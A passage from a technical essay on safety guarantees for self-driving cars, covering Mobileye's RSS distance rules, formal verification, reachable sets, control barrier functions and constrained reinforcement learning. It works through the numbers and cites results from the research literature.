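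RSS needs further assumptions to handle hidden traffic. If a car pulling out past a building had to allow for an unseen vehicle at any speed, it could never pull out. RSS therefore lets it assume a maximum speed for unseen vehicles, and requires it to approach slowly enough to be safe up to that speed. On a motorway, the car ahead may be hiding a stationary one. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 45 metres even with instant braking at 10 m/s², and drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If the car ahead instead swerves at the last moment, the follower may hit the stationary car without being to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party, because the driver who broke the rules was not involved in the collision.

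### What a computer has checked

Mobileye's researchers wrote their proofs by hand, and some are only sketches. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated the straight-road rules precisely enough for a computer and found several inconsistencies. For instance, the original formula uses the other car's exact current speed, although a real car gets that speed only after a delay. They also examined nine automatic verification tools and found that none could represent the problem.

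Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In their model, two cars choose any permitted acceleration while the gap is safe, and otherwise make the proper response. They then move according to the equations of motion, and the cycle repeats any number of times. The proof relies on a condition that every cycle preserves, where $x_r$ and $x_f$ are the positions of follower and leader:

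$$x_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\min}}\ \le\ x_f+\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

In other words, if both cars braked now, the follower would stop no further along the road than the leader. Strauss and Mitsch proved that these distances prevent a collision, both when the cars travel in the same direction and when they approach each other head-on and both must brake. They also proved that the distances are minimal, since starting any closer allows a collision in the worst case. Only different assumptions, or a different response such as swerving, could therefore shorten the 83 metres in the example.

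Strauss and Mitsch also proved that simple controllers built within these rules remain safe, including after translation into Python code (ignoring the rounding of decimal numbers). Automatically generated monitors can then detect when a car's behaviour departs from the model. However, the proof covers only two cars in one lane, without junctions or hidden traffic, and the model leaves out tyre friction. They left sideways movement to future work because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping first.

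The model also assumes that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's hardest braking, and the original formula can be wrong when it isn't. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the formula compares only where the cars stop, not where they are on the way. Suppose an automated car that can always brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at no more than 6 m/s², both at 30 m/s, with the earlier reaction time and acceleration. The formula gives a safe distance of 2.4 metres. But the gap would shrink by 6.2 metres before the car slowed to the lorry's speed, so the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving. This matters in practice because Mobileye itself suggests setting a higher braking value for automated cars. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula.

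Hasuo raises the broader problem that someone has to write and prove a rule for each of a huge number of types of driving situation. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because a proved rule remains valid and can protect a car in the situations it covers. Shashua (2017) is more confident, reporting in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that RSS fits all 37 scenarios in a US government classification that covers 99.4% of six million crashes. This is good evidence that the rules assign blame sensibly in familiar crashes, but it does not show how many of those crashes RSS would have prevented. A classification of past crashes also can't include new types that automated cars might cause.

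### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Critics of the 2017 paper said that RSS protects manufacturers from liability more than it protects people. Shashua called this a misunderstanding, saying that human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". If another driver breaks the rules, an RSS car has to take evasive action when it can, even if that means crossing a solid line, but not if it would risk causing a separate crash. Shashua defended this restriction by arguing that a car can't reliably judge which of two crashes is less serious, since the car it hits might have a baby in the back seat. He added that if society wanted cars to make that choice, the rules could allow it and assign all the blame to whoever started the chain of events.

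The reply answers the accusation about motive, but not all of the criticism. The 2017 paper requires evasive action only if some manoeuvre would avoid the collision altogether. As written, it does not require a car to brake to make an unavoidable crash less severe, although a designer could easily add that. The rules also let a car with a green light drive as if a pedestrian waiting at a crossing will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not to blame. A careful human driver who saw a group of children at the kerb might slow down anyway.

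A definition of reasonable behaviour can leave out a lot, as the figures for pedestrians show. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a reaction time of half a second and acceleration and braking of at most 2 m/s². Under these assumptions, the person moves at most 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car needs to keep only that area clear, even though a child chasing a ball would run further.

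Mobileye defends such limits with the example of a street lined with parked cars. A car that allowed for every child who might ride out on a fast electric bike would have to crawl, and no human drives like that. Society accepts some "reasonable risk" in return for getting around. This is a fair defence, but it means that RSS moves part of the risk from the car's decisions to the definition of reasonable behaviour rather than removing it.

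### The gap that other drivers fill

On a busy motorway, other drivers tend to move into a gap of 83 metres. Each time one does, the automated car has to drop back, which opens another gap for someone to fill. Long gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is five metres long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with 83-metre gaps and about 4,100 with 21-metre gaps.

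Mobileye's researchers have always treated excessive caution as a fault. In the 2017 paper, they reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a rule would block traffic in most societies. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* argues that a precise boundary between safe and unsafe lets a car drive more assertively than an uncertain system could. In the 2018 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also address sudden braking by letting the car start braking early and build up gradually. The same inductive proof works for this gentler profile, which reduces the risk of surprising the driver behind but does not stop others from cutting in.

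The most effective way to shorten the safe distance is to assume harder braking. Hasuo describes $b_{\min}$ as the follower's maximum comfortable braking, so much of the 83 metres is there to keep braking comfortable. A car that is prepared to brake at 8 m/s² can follow at 21 metres, but it must be able to brake that hard. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why it might not be able to, including worn, wet or overheated brakes and poor tyres. A downhill slope also reduces braking, and a bend uses part of the tyres' grip for turning. If the car at 21 metres manages only 4 m/s² when the leader brakes at 8 m/s², in the worst case it hits the leader after about 2.6 seconds, at a relative speed of nearly 14 m/s (50 km/h).

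A single set of values that was safe on an icy hill would make the car too cautious to be useful on a dry, flat road. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into small categories, each with its own values and proof. The car would have to recognise which category it was in. If it mistook ice for a wet road, the proof would be correct but would apply to the wrong conditions.

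### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what a driver is entitled to expect of others. When IEEE (2022), an engineering body that publishes technical standards, reviewed the rules in January 2022, it found only two such values in regulation. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any need to brake at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency, and a German regulation lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

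IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. For a set of common situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must include. When the automated car is following another vehicle, for example, the model must include a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead brakes. If there is a vehicle behind, the model must include a longest reaction time and a minimum braking rate for that driver. The standard is not tied to RSS and gives the limits as symbols rather than numbers, so two companies can both follow it and arrive at very different distances. IEEE excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

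Work on the standard has continued. A 2025 guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose and validate values, and IEEE (2026) reported in May that it had published an amendment that adds situations and types of road user. The working group's eight voting companies include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

IEEE calls behaviour "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but it sets no minimum for that rate. Its review of research on pedestrians includes average crossing speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s and a maximum of 12.4 m/s, the top speed of a world-class sprinter. Limiting the assumed pedestrian speed to near the average would exclude anyone running for a bus, while setting the limit at the maximum would bring cars almost to a halt near any pavement.

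Choosing a value between these extremes means deciding how often people may exceed it, which brings back the statistical problem that the proof was meant to avoid. Estimating how often people exceed a limit is easier than measuring deaths, because every recorded journey shows how people brake, react and walk. But a regulator who wants a limit that people almost never exceed still needs records of very rare behaviour.

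## The case for computed guarantees: reachable sets and barrier functions

RSS handles each type of traffic situation with its own rule, which someone has to write and prove. In more general methods from control engineering, a computer uses a model of how vehicles and people can move to work out which actions are safe in the present situation. One group of methods calculates *reachable sets*, all the positions and speeds that a road user could have at a given future time. Another uses a *barrier function* to measure the car's margin of safety, and limits how fast that margin may shrink.

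Checking every situation in advance is infeasible. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, considered ten other vehicles on a five-lane road and allowed each variable, such as a speed or a lane width, only 20 values. That gives about $10^{82}$ situations. Krasowski adds that every update to a learned policy would mean repeating the whole check. With *online verification*, the car checks only its current situation each time it makes a new plan. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

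### Everywhere that others could go

Many planners predict the most likely path of each vehicle and steer around it, as the 2016 merging car did. *Set-based prediction* covers every path that the model allows. Let $X_0$ be the states that another vehicle may be in now, given measurement errors, and let $U$ be the accelerations and steering movements available to it. Its reachable set at time $t$ is

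$$R(t)=\{x(t):\ x(0)\in X_0,\ \dot x=f(x,u),\ u(s)\in U \text{ for } 0\le s\le t\}$$

where $f$ is the vehicle's equation of motion. The vehicle's *occupancy* at time $t$ is all the ground that its body could cover in any of those states. A plan is free of collisions if the ground that the automated car could cover, allowing for its own steering and braking errors, never overlaps with anyone else's occupancy at the same moment.

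These regions grow quickly. Pek and colleagues assume other vehicles can speed up or brake at up to 8 m/s². After $t$ seconds, a vehicle can be $4t^2$ metres ahead of or behind where it would have been at constant speed. That is 0.6 metres after 0.4 seconds, 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. If the same limit applied sideways, any vehicle could be in the next lane within a second, and the predicted regions would soon block the whole road.

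Assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules keeps the regions manageable. Pek and colleagues assume that vehicles do not reverse, accelerate beyond a set top speed, or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, also assume that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the automated car. Each assumption gives a region containing all the behaviour it permits, so the overlap of these regions contains everything a law-abiding driver could do.

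If a driver breaks a rule, the system drops that assumption for that driver and predicts a larger region. It does this only after the violation, so when a driver crosses the centre line without warning, the car is still following a plan that did not account for it. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* therefore calls the guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In the terms used earlier, this is worst-case safety with the highway code as part of the model.

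As with RSS, the guarantee depends heavily on the numbers assumed. For pedestrians, Pek and colleagues assume an acceleration of at most 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone standing at the kerb would need 2.5 seconds to reach a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, and most people set off faster than that.

### A verified way out

The 2016 merging car's path could end where the car had no clear way to continue. To prevent this, Pek and colleagues build each plan from the first stretch of the intended path, followed by a *fail-safe trajectory* that brakes or swerves the car to a place of safety. Wang and Althoff require the plan to end in an *invariably safe* state, from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. For them, the car must be aligned with its lane and far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if that vehicle brakes hard. After a lane change, it must also leave enough room for the vehicle behind.

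The car always keeps its latest verified plan in memory, which allows a proof by induction. It sets off only when it has a verified plan. While driving the first part of that plan, it measures the traffic again and tries to verify a new one. If it succeeds in time, it switches to the new plan. Otherwise, it carries out the fail-safe part of the old plan.

The old plan is still safe because it already allowed for everything the other road users could do, including whatever they can do next. The car therefore begins the next cycle with a verified plan whether or not it has found a new one, and the same argument applies again. If it never finds another plan, it ends up in the invariably safe state and can wait there.

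This arrangement tolerates failure well because, if the car cannot find a good plan in time, it already has an acceptable one. Pek and colleagues suggest storing that plan in a separate memory so that the car can still carry it out if the main computer fails. The software that proposes paths needs no certification, since the car never carries out an unsafe one. *SanDRA* (2025) therefore lets a language model choose manoeuvres, checks them against set-based predictions, and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel.

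The fallback also limits which plans the car can accept, because the prediction has to extend until the car has reached safety. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses fail-safe braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution. From 14 m/s (50 km/h), that takes 3.5 seconds. In that time, another car accelerating at 8 m/s² could get 49 metres further than it would at constant speed. Braking at 8 m/s² would halve the time and cut the 49 metres to about 12. Gentler braking therefore makes the car reject many more plans.

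Wang and Althoff tested the method without any learning, by giving the car random actions and correcting them to the nearest verified plan. They used 2,816 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways and replaced one recorded vehicle with the automated car. The car replanned every 0.4 seconds and looked two seconds ahead. It never caused a collision, as expected from the proof.

In 16.5% of the scenes, the car could not find a verifiable way to control its speed even at the start, although a human had driven through each of them. Some of these drivers were probably following more closely than the safe-distance formula allows. In a further 11.5%, another vehicle caused a collision with the car. This figure probably overstates the risk on a real motorway, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react when the car behaved differently from the original.

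Wang and Althoff also set the maximum braking rate at 11.5 m/s², above the 10 m/s² that the German regulation allows a car to assume for vehicles ahead. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds and equal braking, a car could follow another at 9 metres when both are travelling at 30 m/s. If its tyres limited it to 8 m/s² while the car ahead braked at 11.5 m/s², it would need 26 metres.

Computing time is also a problem. Wang and Althoff's check took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans, though they expect faster code to reduce this. Pek lists speed among the reasons earlier methods were not ready for cars, since some planners replan 20 times a second or more. Computing time also varies with the number of road users nearby. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* deals with this by calculating a rough, cautious answer first,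 then refining it if time allows. A late answer is not dangerous in itself, because the car still has its fallback, but frequent late answers will make the car brake often for no good reason.

### A game against the worst disturbance

A fail-safe trajectory is fixed in advance, so it has to be safe whatever other drivers might do. But the car can watch them and respond. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* accounts for those responses, so it classifies more situations as safe.

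*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the game mentioned earlier between a controller and an opponent. The opponent chooses the disturbance, such as the braking of the car ahead, and can see the controller's choice at each instant before responding. Real drivers are rarely this hostile or quick, but a car that can stay safe against this opponent can stay safe under any disturbance the model allows.

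Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the game one time step at a time. Let $g(x)$ be the car's present margin, such as its distance from the nearest vehicle, with negative values meaning failure. The *value function* $V$ then satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f$ now gives the next state after the car's action $u$ and the disturbance $d$. $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that the car will ever have if both players do their best from now on. The safe set is exactly the set of states where $V$ is zero or more.

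To calculate $V$, a computer can start by setting it equal to $g$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round looks one step further ahead, and the calculation is finished when nothing changes. In continuous time, the same reasoning leads to a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. In the simplest version,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)=0$$

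where $f$ is again the equation of motion and $V=g$ at the end of the period considered. This version finds the states from which the opponent can force a failure at the end of the period. For safety, engineers solve a variant that counts a failure at any time during it.

For one car following another in a lane, the game is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that both can brake at up to $b$. The opponent does best by making the leader brake as hard as it can, and the follower's best reply is to do the same. If the follower's speed $v$ is at least the leader's speed $v_f$, and the gap is $D$, the smallest gap that results is

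$$V=D+\frac{v_f^2}{2b}-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Requiring $V$ to be at least zero gives the same condition on stopping points that Strauss and Mitsch used in their proof of the RSS rule. RSS then adds an allowance for reaction time.

Most traffic situations have no such formula, so the computer stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, the gap and two speeds need a million grid points. Adding a second vehicle that can also change lanes adds four variables (two for position, one for speed and one for direction), which multiplies the total by 100 million, to $10^{14}$ points for just two other vehicles. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some problems into smaller ones, and faster solutions for systems with linear equations of motion. But Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, rule the method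 out for traffic with many connected cars because the computation it needs grows exponentially.

Where the calculation is possible, the heavy part is done in advance, so the car only has to look up $V$ on the road. The safe set is also as large as the model permits, so any remaining conservatism comes from the disturbances the designer chose to allow or from the coarseness of the grid.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

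Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use barrier functions to avoid the difficult task of computing reachable sets. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the car's situation that is zero or more wherever the car should stay. The car may then take only actions for which

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (In the general version, any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero can replace $\alpha h$.) If the condition always holds, $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$. The margin can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

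Some earlier versions required $h$ never to decrease. This is also safe, but a car with a 200-metre gap could not close it at all. The condition used by Ames and colleagues gives the car more freedom when its margin is large and becomes strict only near the boundary. They also show that a car pushed slightly outside the safe region by an error will return if $h$ satisfies the condition there too.

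Take a rule that the car should stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead:

$$h=D-1.5v$$

The gap changes at a rate of $v_f-v$, and the car's own speed changes at its acceleration $a$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the condition becomes

$$v_f-v-1.5a\ \ge\ -0.5\,(D-1.5v)$$

Suppose the car is doing 25 m/s, 40 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s. Then $h$ is 2.5 metres and the condition is $-5-1.5a\ge-1.25$, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If $h$ were never allowed to fall, it would have to brake at 3.3 m/s². With $\alpha=2$, it would not have to brake yet. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the car brake earlier and more gently.

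A driver or planner will usually want something else, such as accelerating at 1 m/s² to reach a chosen cruising speed. The safety system then solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest allowed action to the desired one, $a_{\text{des}}$:

$$\min_a\ (a-a_{\text{des}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_f-v-1.5a\ge-0.5h$$

Here the answer is to brake at 2.5 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the system changes nothing. When the car can also steer or has several vehicles around it, each barrier function adds another inequality. In Ames and colleagues' models, these inequalities are linear in the controls, so the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly. They mention controllers based on quadratic programs running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. Their own cruise controller lets the car miss its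 chosen speed when necessary to meet the safety condition.

In this example, the method needs only the gap, both speeds and how the car's acceleration responds to the controls, not a prediction of what the leader will do next. Choosing $h$ is the difficult part. If $h$ were the gap, its rate of change would be $v_f-v$, which does not contain $a$, so the condition would not constrain how hard the car brakes. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) covers cases like this with higher-order barrier functions and applies them to cruise control.

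### When the brakes are too weak

Now suppose the car ahead is doing only 10 m/s, perhaps because it has just pulled into the lane. The gap is still 40 metres, so $h$ is still 2.5, but the condition becomes $-15-1.5a\ge-1.25$. The following car must brake at about 9.2 m/s² or harder. If its tyres can deliver only 8 m/s², no allowed action meets the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

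The failure here is a false alarm. If the leader keeps its speed, braking at 8 m/s² keeps $h$ at 1.9 or above. A larger $\alpha$ would have avoided the false alarm, but raising $\alpha$ doesn't solve the problem in general, because $\alpha$ drops out of the condition when $h$ is zero. The car then has to brake at $(v-v_f)/1.5$ or more, which exceeds 8 m/s² if it is closing on the car ahead at over 12 m/s.

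Some states that count as safe leave the car unable to stop in time. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind a stationary vehicle, has $h=0$, but it needs 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². So $h=D-1.5v$ is not a valid safety certificate for a car with limited brakes. Researchers call such a function a *candidate* barrier function because nobody has shown that an allowed action exists at every state in the set.

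Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the condition's short horizon. The condition lets the margin shrink by a fixed fraction at each step, whatever the car's speed, but stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. By the time the condition requires hard braking, the car may not have enough room to stop.

One remedy is to build the braking limit into $h$. Oh and colleagues prove that the value function of the safety game is always a valid barrier function and covers the whole safe set. For the two cars in a lane, this means using $V$ in place of $h$. If the leader brakes as hard as possible, the condition becomes

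$$a\ \le\ -b\left(1-\frac{\alpha V}{v}\right)$$

Since $V$ is never negative inside the safe set, the car never has to brake harder than $b$. The table compares the two functions for a car at 25 m/s with a 40-metre gap, $\alpha=0.5$ and $b=8$ m/s².

| Speed of the car ahead | Braking required with $h=D-1.5v$ | Braking required with $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 9.2 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |
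| 0 m/s | 15.8 m/s² | 7.9 m/s² |

$V$ requires more braking than the 1.5-second rule when the leader is fast, because it accounts for the leader braking suddenly, and less when the leader is slow or stationary. This version of $V$ leaves no time to react and would eventually let the car follow very closely, so a real system would need extra distance.

Engineers have found similar remedies for other simple cases. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Supplemental material for “Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs”*, derive two functions for cruise control that respect a limit on braking force. They leave out air resistance, which only helps the car slow down. In the 2017 paper, Ames and colleagues left open the question of how to design barrier functions for more complicated systems with limited controls. Nine years later, Xu and colleagues write that there is still no general method.

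The missing guarantee matters in practice. Xu and colleagues simulated dense traffic at a roundabout and a junction in Aachen, where the same unsafe driving policies controlled all the cars. Without protection, the cars collided 1.39 times per kilometre. Five systems that applied the barrier condition one step at a time reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22. Every remaining collision followed a step at which the optimisation problem had no solution. Rough geometry was not the main cause, because cars still collided 0.61 times per kilometre under the system that used the exact shapes of the cars and the road.

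Their own system looks further ahead by predicting what would happen if every car braked to a standstill along its route. It applies the barrier condition to the smallest gap that would occur along the way. Braking is then always an allowed action, so the problem always has a solution. The proof is by induction and closely resembles the one for fail-safe trajectories, since both rely on a fallback maneuver that the car has already checked. The system had no collisions in 60 one-minute runs and used about 13 of the 100 milliseconds available per step. But the proof covers only the instants at which the cars make decisions, and it assumes that every vehicle cooperates and broadcasts its position, speed and route without delay.

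### What makes the methods cautious

Wang and Althoff made a rare direct comparison between reachable sets and a barrier function. They again gave the car random actions and varied how far ahead it planned, from 0.04 to 4 seconds. The barrier method caused more collisions and departures from the road as this period grew, while the reachability method caused none. In one scene, the barrier method allowed for vehicles braking in their lanes but not for one that changed lanes within a second. The comparison is evidence against applying a barrier condition over a long plan, but not against barrier methods in general, since Wang had designed this one to choose one action at a time.

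Each method can be too cautious for reasons unrelated to traffic. Oh and colleagues point out that a barrier function written by hand usually covers only part of the true safe set. Reachability software simplifies the shapes of its sets to save time, and in Wang and Althoff's study the simplified safe set kept about 92% of the original area. Better mathematics or faster computers can recover the missing parts of the safe set.

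Uncertainty about other people is harder to remove. Xu and colleagues replaced all 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of the Aachen roundabout with cars under their system. Human drivers entered ahead of an approaching car about half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away. The automated cars did so when it was 1.4 seconds away, without a collision, partly because each one knew where the others were going and that they would brake if necessary. The system also ignored right of way, so the approaching car sometimes had to slow down. A car sharing the roundabout with human drivers has to allow for every exit they might take and for the possibility that they will not brake, which makes many of those gaps unusable.

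## The case for learning under a limit on unsafe events

A car that learns from experience can find out how often other drivers brake to let it in, whereas a computed guarantee has to allow for drivers who don't. The designer of a constrained Markov decision process chooses only the reward, the costs and the limit on those costs, and doesn't have to decide in advance how hard a lorry can brake or how fast a pedestrian can step off the kerb.

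### A limit instead of a weight

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the limit. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

A simpler approach is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward. The right weight is hard to choose, as numbers from an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrate. One policy earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, another earns 70 at a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Only the second is acceptable, but with a weight of 2 the first still scores higher, by 66 to 60. The second scores higher only if the weight exceeds 20/7, or about 2.9. A designer doesn't know these totals before training, so finding the right weight means training a policy, measuring its cost and trying again. Adding a comfort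 term to the reward could change the weight needed and require a new search, while the limit would stay at 8.

A limit is also easier to discuss than a weight. People outside the company can argue about whether one near miss in a hundred merges is acceptable, but they can hardly argue about whether 2.9 is the right weight. The limit can also vary with conditions. Li and colleagues, for example, tied it to traffic density and the user's tolerance for risk.

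Another way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to cancel the whole reward after a violation. NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded drives, scores plans this way, so hitting something or running a red light reduces the score to zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that training directly on such a score can be unstable because the learning signal is sparse. A planner that fails most of the time gets zero for almost everything it tries, so a plan that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that fails badly.

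Most algorithms for the constrained problem work with its *Lagrangian*:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is a weight on cost that the algorithm computes, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers its score without bound, so it can't be the best. If a policy is within the limit, its lowest score comes at $\lambda=0$ and equals its reward. The policy with the highest lowest score is therefore the one that earns the most reward while meeting the limit.

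### One round of training

The standard method for cars is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a popular learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, set out one round of training. First, the current policy drives for 20,000 steps in a simulator, which records the reward and the cost of each step. The algorithm then averages the total cost of the completed episodes, $\hat J_C$, and adjusts the multiplier. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

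$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The multiplier goes up after a round that exceeded the limit and down after a round that stayed below it.

Finally, the algorithm updates the policy. One network estimates the future reward from each state and another estimates the future cost, so a crash also counts against the decisions that led to it. An action that raises expected reward by 3 and expected cost by 0.8 has a net value of $3-0.8\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$ that is 1.4, and the policy becomes more likely to choose the action. With $\lambda=5$ it is −1, and the policy becomes less likely to. (Some versions update the policy first and the multiplier afterwards.)

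While $\lambda$ is below 2.9, the algorithm picks the textbook's reckless policy, whose cost exceeds the limit by 4, so $\lambda$ rises by $4\eta$ a round. Once $\lambda$ passes 2.9, the algorithm picks the textbook's careful policy, and $\lambda$ falls by $3\eta$ a round. The algorithm therefore keeps switching between the two. In the long run it picks the reckless policy in three rounds out of seven, which makes the average cost exactly 8.

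*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves its guarantee for a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. In the example, this mixture earns 78.6 on average, compared with 70 for the careful policy, and counts as a better solution. But it uses the reckless policy for three trips in seven, which few passengers would want. In practice, a neural network changes gradually instead of jumping between two policies, and engineers normally keep the last version. The proof doesn't cover that version because it applies only to the mixture.

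### Solving for the multiplier at every step

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which dates from 2017, avoids a multiplier that builds up over time. At each update, it looks for the best new policy among those close to the current one, a neighbourhood known as the *trust region*. Wen and colleagues write the update for network weights $\theta$, starting from $\theta_k$, as

$$\max_\theta\ g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

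Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, and $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's choice of actions. The first constraint keeps the predicted cost within the limit, and the second keeps the step inside the trust region, where the linear predictions are reasonably accurate. The algorithm recalculates the multipliers for both constraints at every update. If no step satisfies both, it takes a step that lowers the cost, regardless of reward.

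In 2020, Wen and colleagues added parallel learners to CPO. Four simulated cars share a policy but explore different situations, and the policy learns only from cars whose data allow an update within the limit. At 50 km/h in a three-metre-wide lane, the cars stayed in lane throughout training and learned about 35% faster than with ordinary CPO. With PPO and no limit, the car left the lane several times before it learned to stay in it.

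Their second test was a junction without signals, where one policy controlled three cars. A collision incurred a cost of 50, and the limit on expected cost was 5. Both constrained methods kept the expected cost near 5, while PPO ended at about 30. This is a clear improvement, but if discounting is ignored, a limit of 5 allows a collision in one crossing out of ten. Wen and colleagues prefer a policy whose cost is closer to the limit, since a more cautious policy is slower. That makes sense as optimisation, but it also means that a successful algorithm will cause as many collisions as the limit allows.

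### Meeting the limit with a crash in every twenty merges

Suppose a crash has a cost of 20, each second spent too close to another vehicle has a cost of 1, and the limit is an expected cost of 1 per merge. A bold policy crashes in one merge out of 20 and keeps its distance in the rest. Its average cost is 20/20, or 1, so it meets the limit. A gentler policy never crashes but spends one second too close in every merge, so its average cost is also 1. The Lagrangian penalises both equally whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the bold policy scores higher if it merges even slightly faster.

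The designer could raise the cost of a crash to 20,000, which would cut the allowance to one crash in 20,000 merges but bring back the variance problem from the 2016 argument. A separate limit for crashes would also distinguish the two policies, and the method can handle several limits at once, but the learner would still have to measure a very small crash rate.

### Results in simulated traffic

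Many driving studies use MetaDrive, a simulator that builds random roads from curves, junctions, ramps and roundabouts. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on 20 such roads and tested them on 20 new ones, with accidents blocking the way in many places. Each collision or departure from the lane added 1 to the safety cost.

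| Method | Trips that reached the destination | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

Adding the Lagrangian to PPO cut the cost by five-sixths, which is good evidence that the method works. It also reduced the number of completed trips, and TRPO-Lagrangian, a version with a stricter trust region, rarely completed one. Hu and colleagues' method had the lowest cost and completed the most trips. It adds a second multiplier for a short-term constraint, under which a network checks whether the car will stay in acceptable states for the next five steps. The examples that train this network come from hand-written rules about speed, heading and time-to-collision, so some of the improvement may be due to engineering knowledge rather than experience. Even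 this method averaged more than one collision or lane departure per trip, since a trip counts as a success if the car arrives, even if it hit something on the way.

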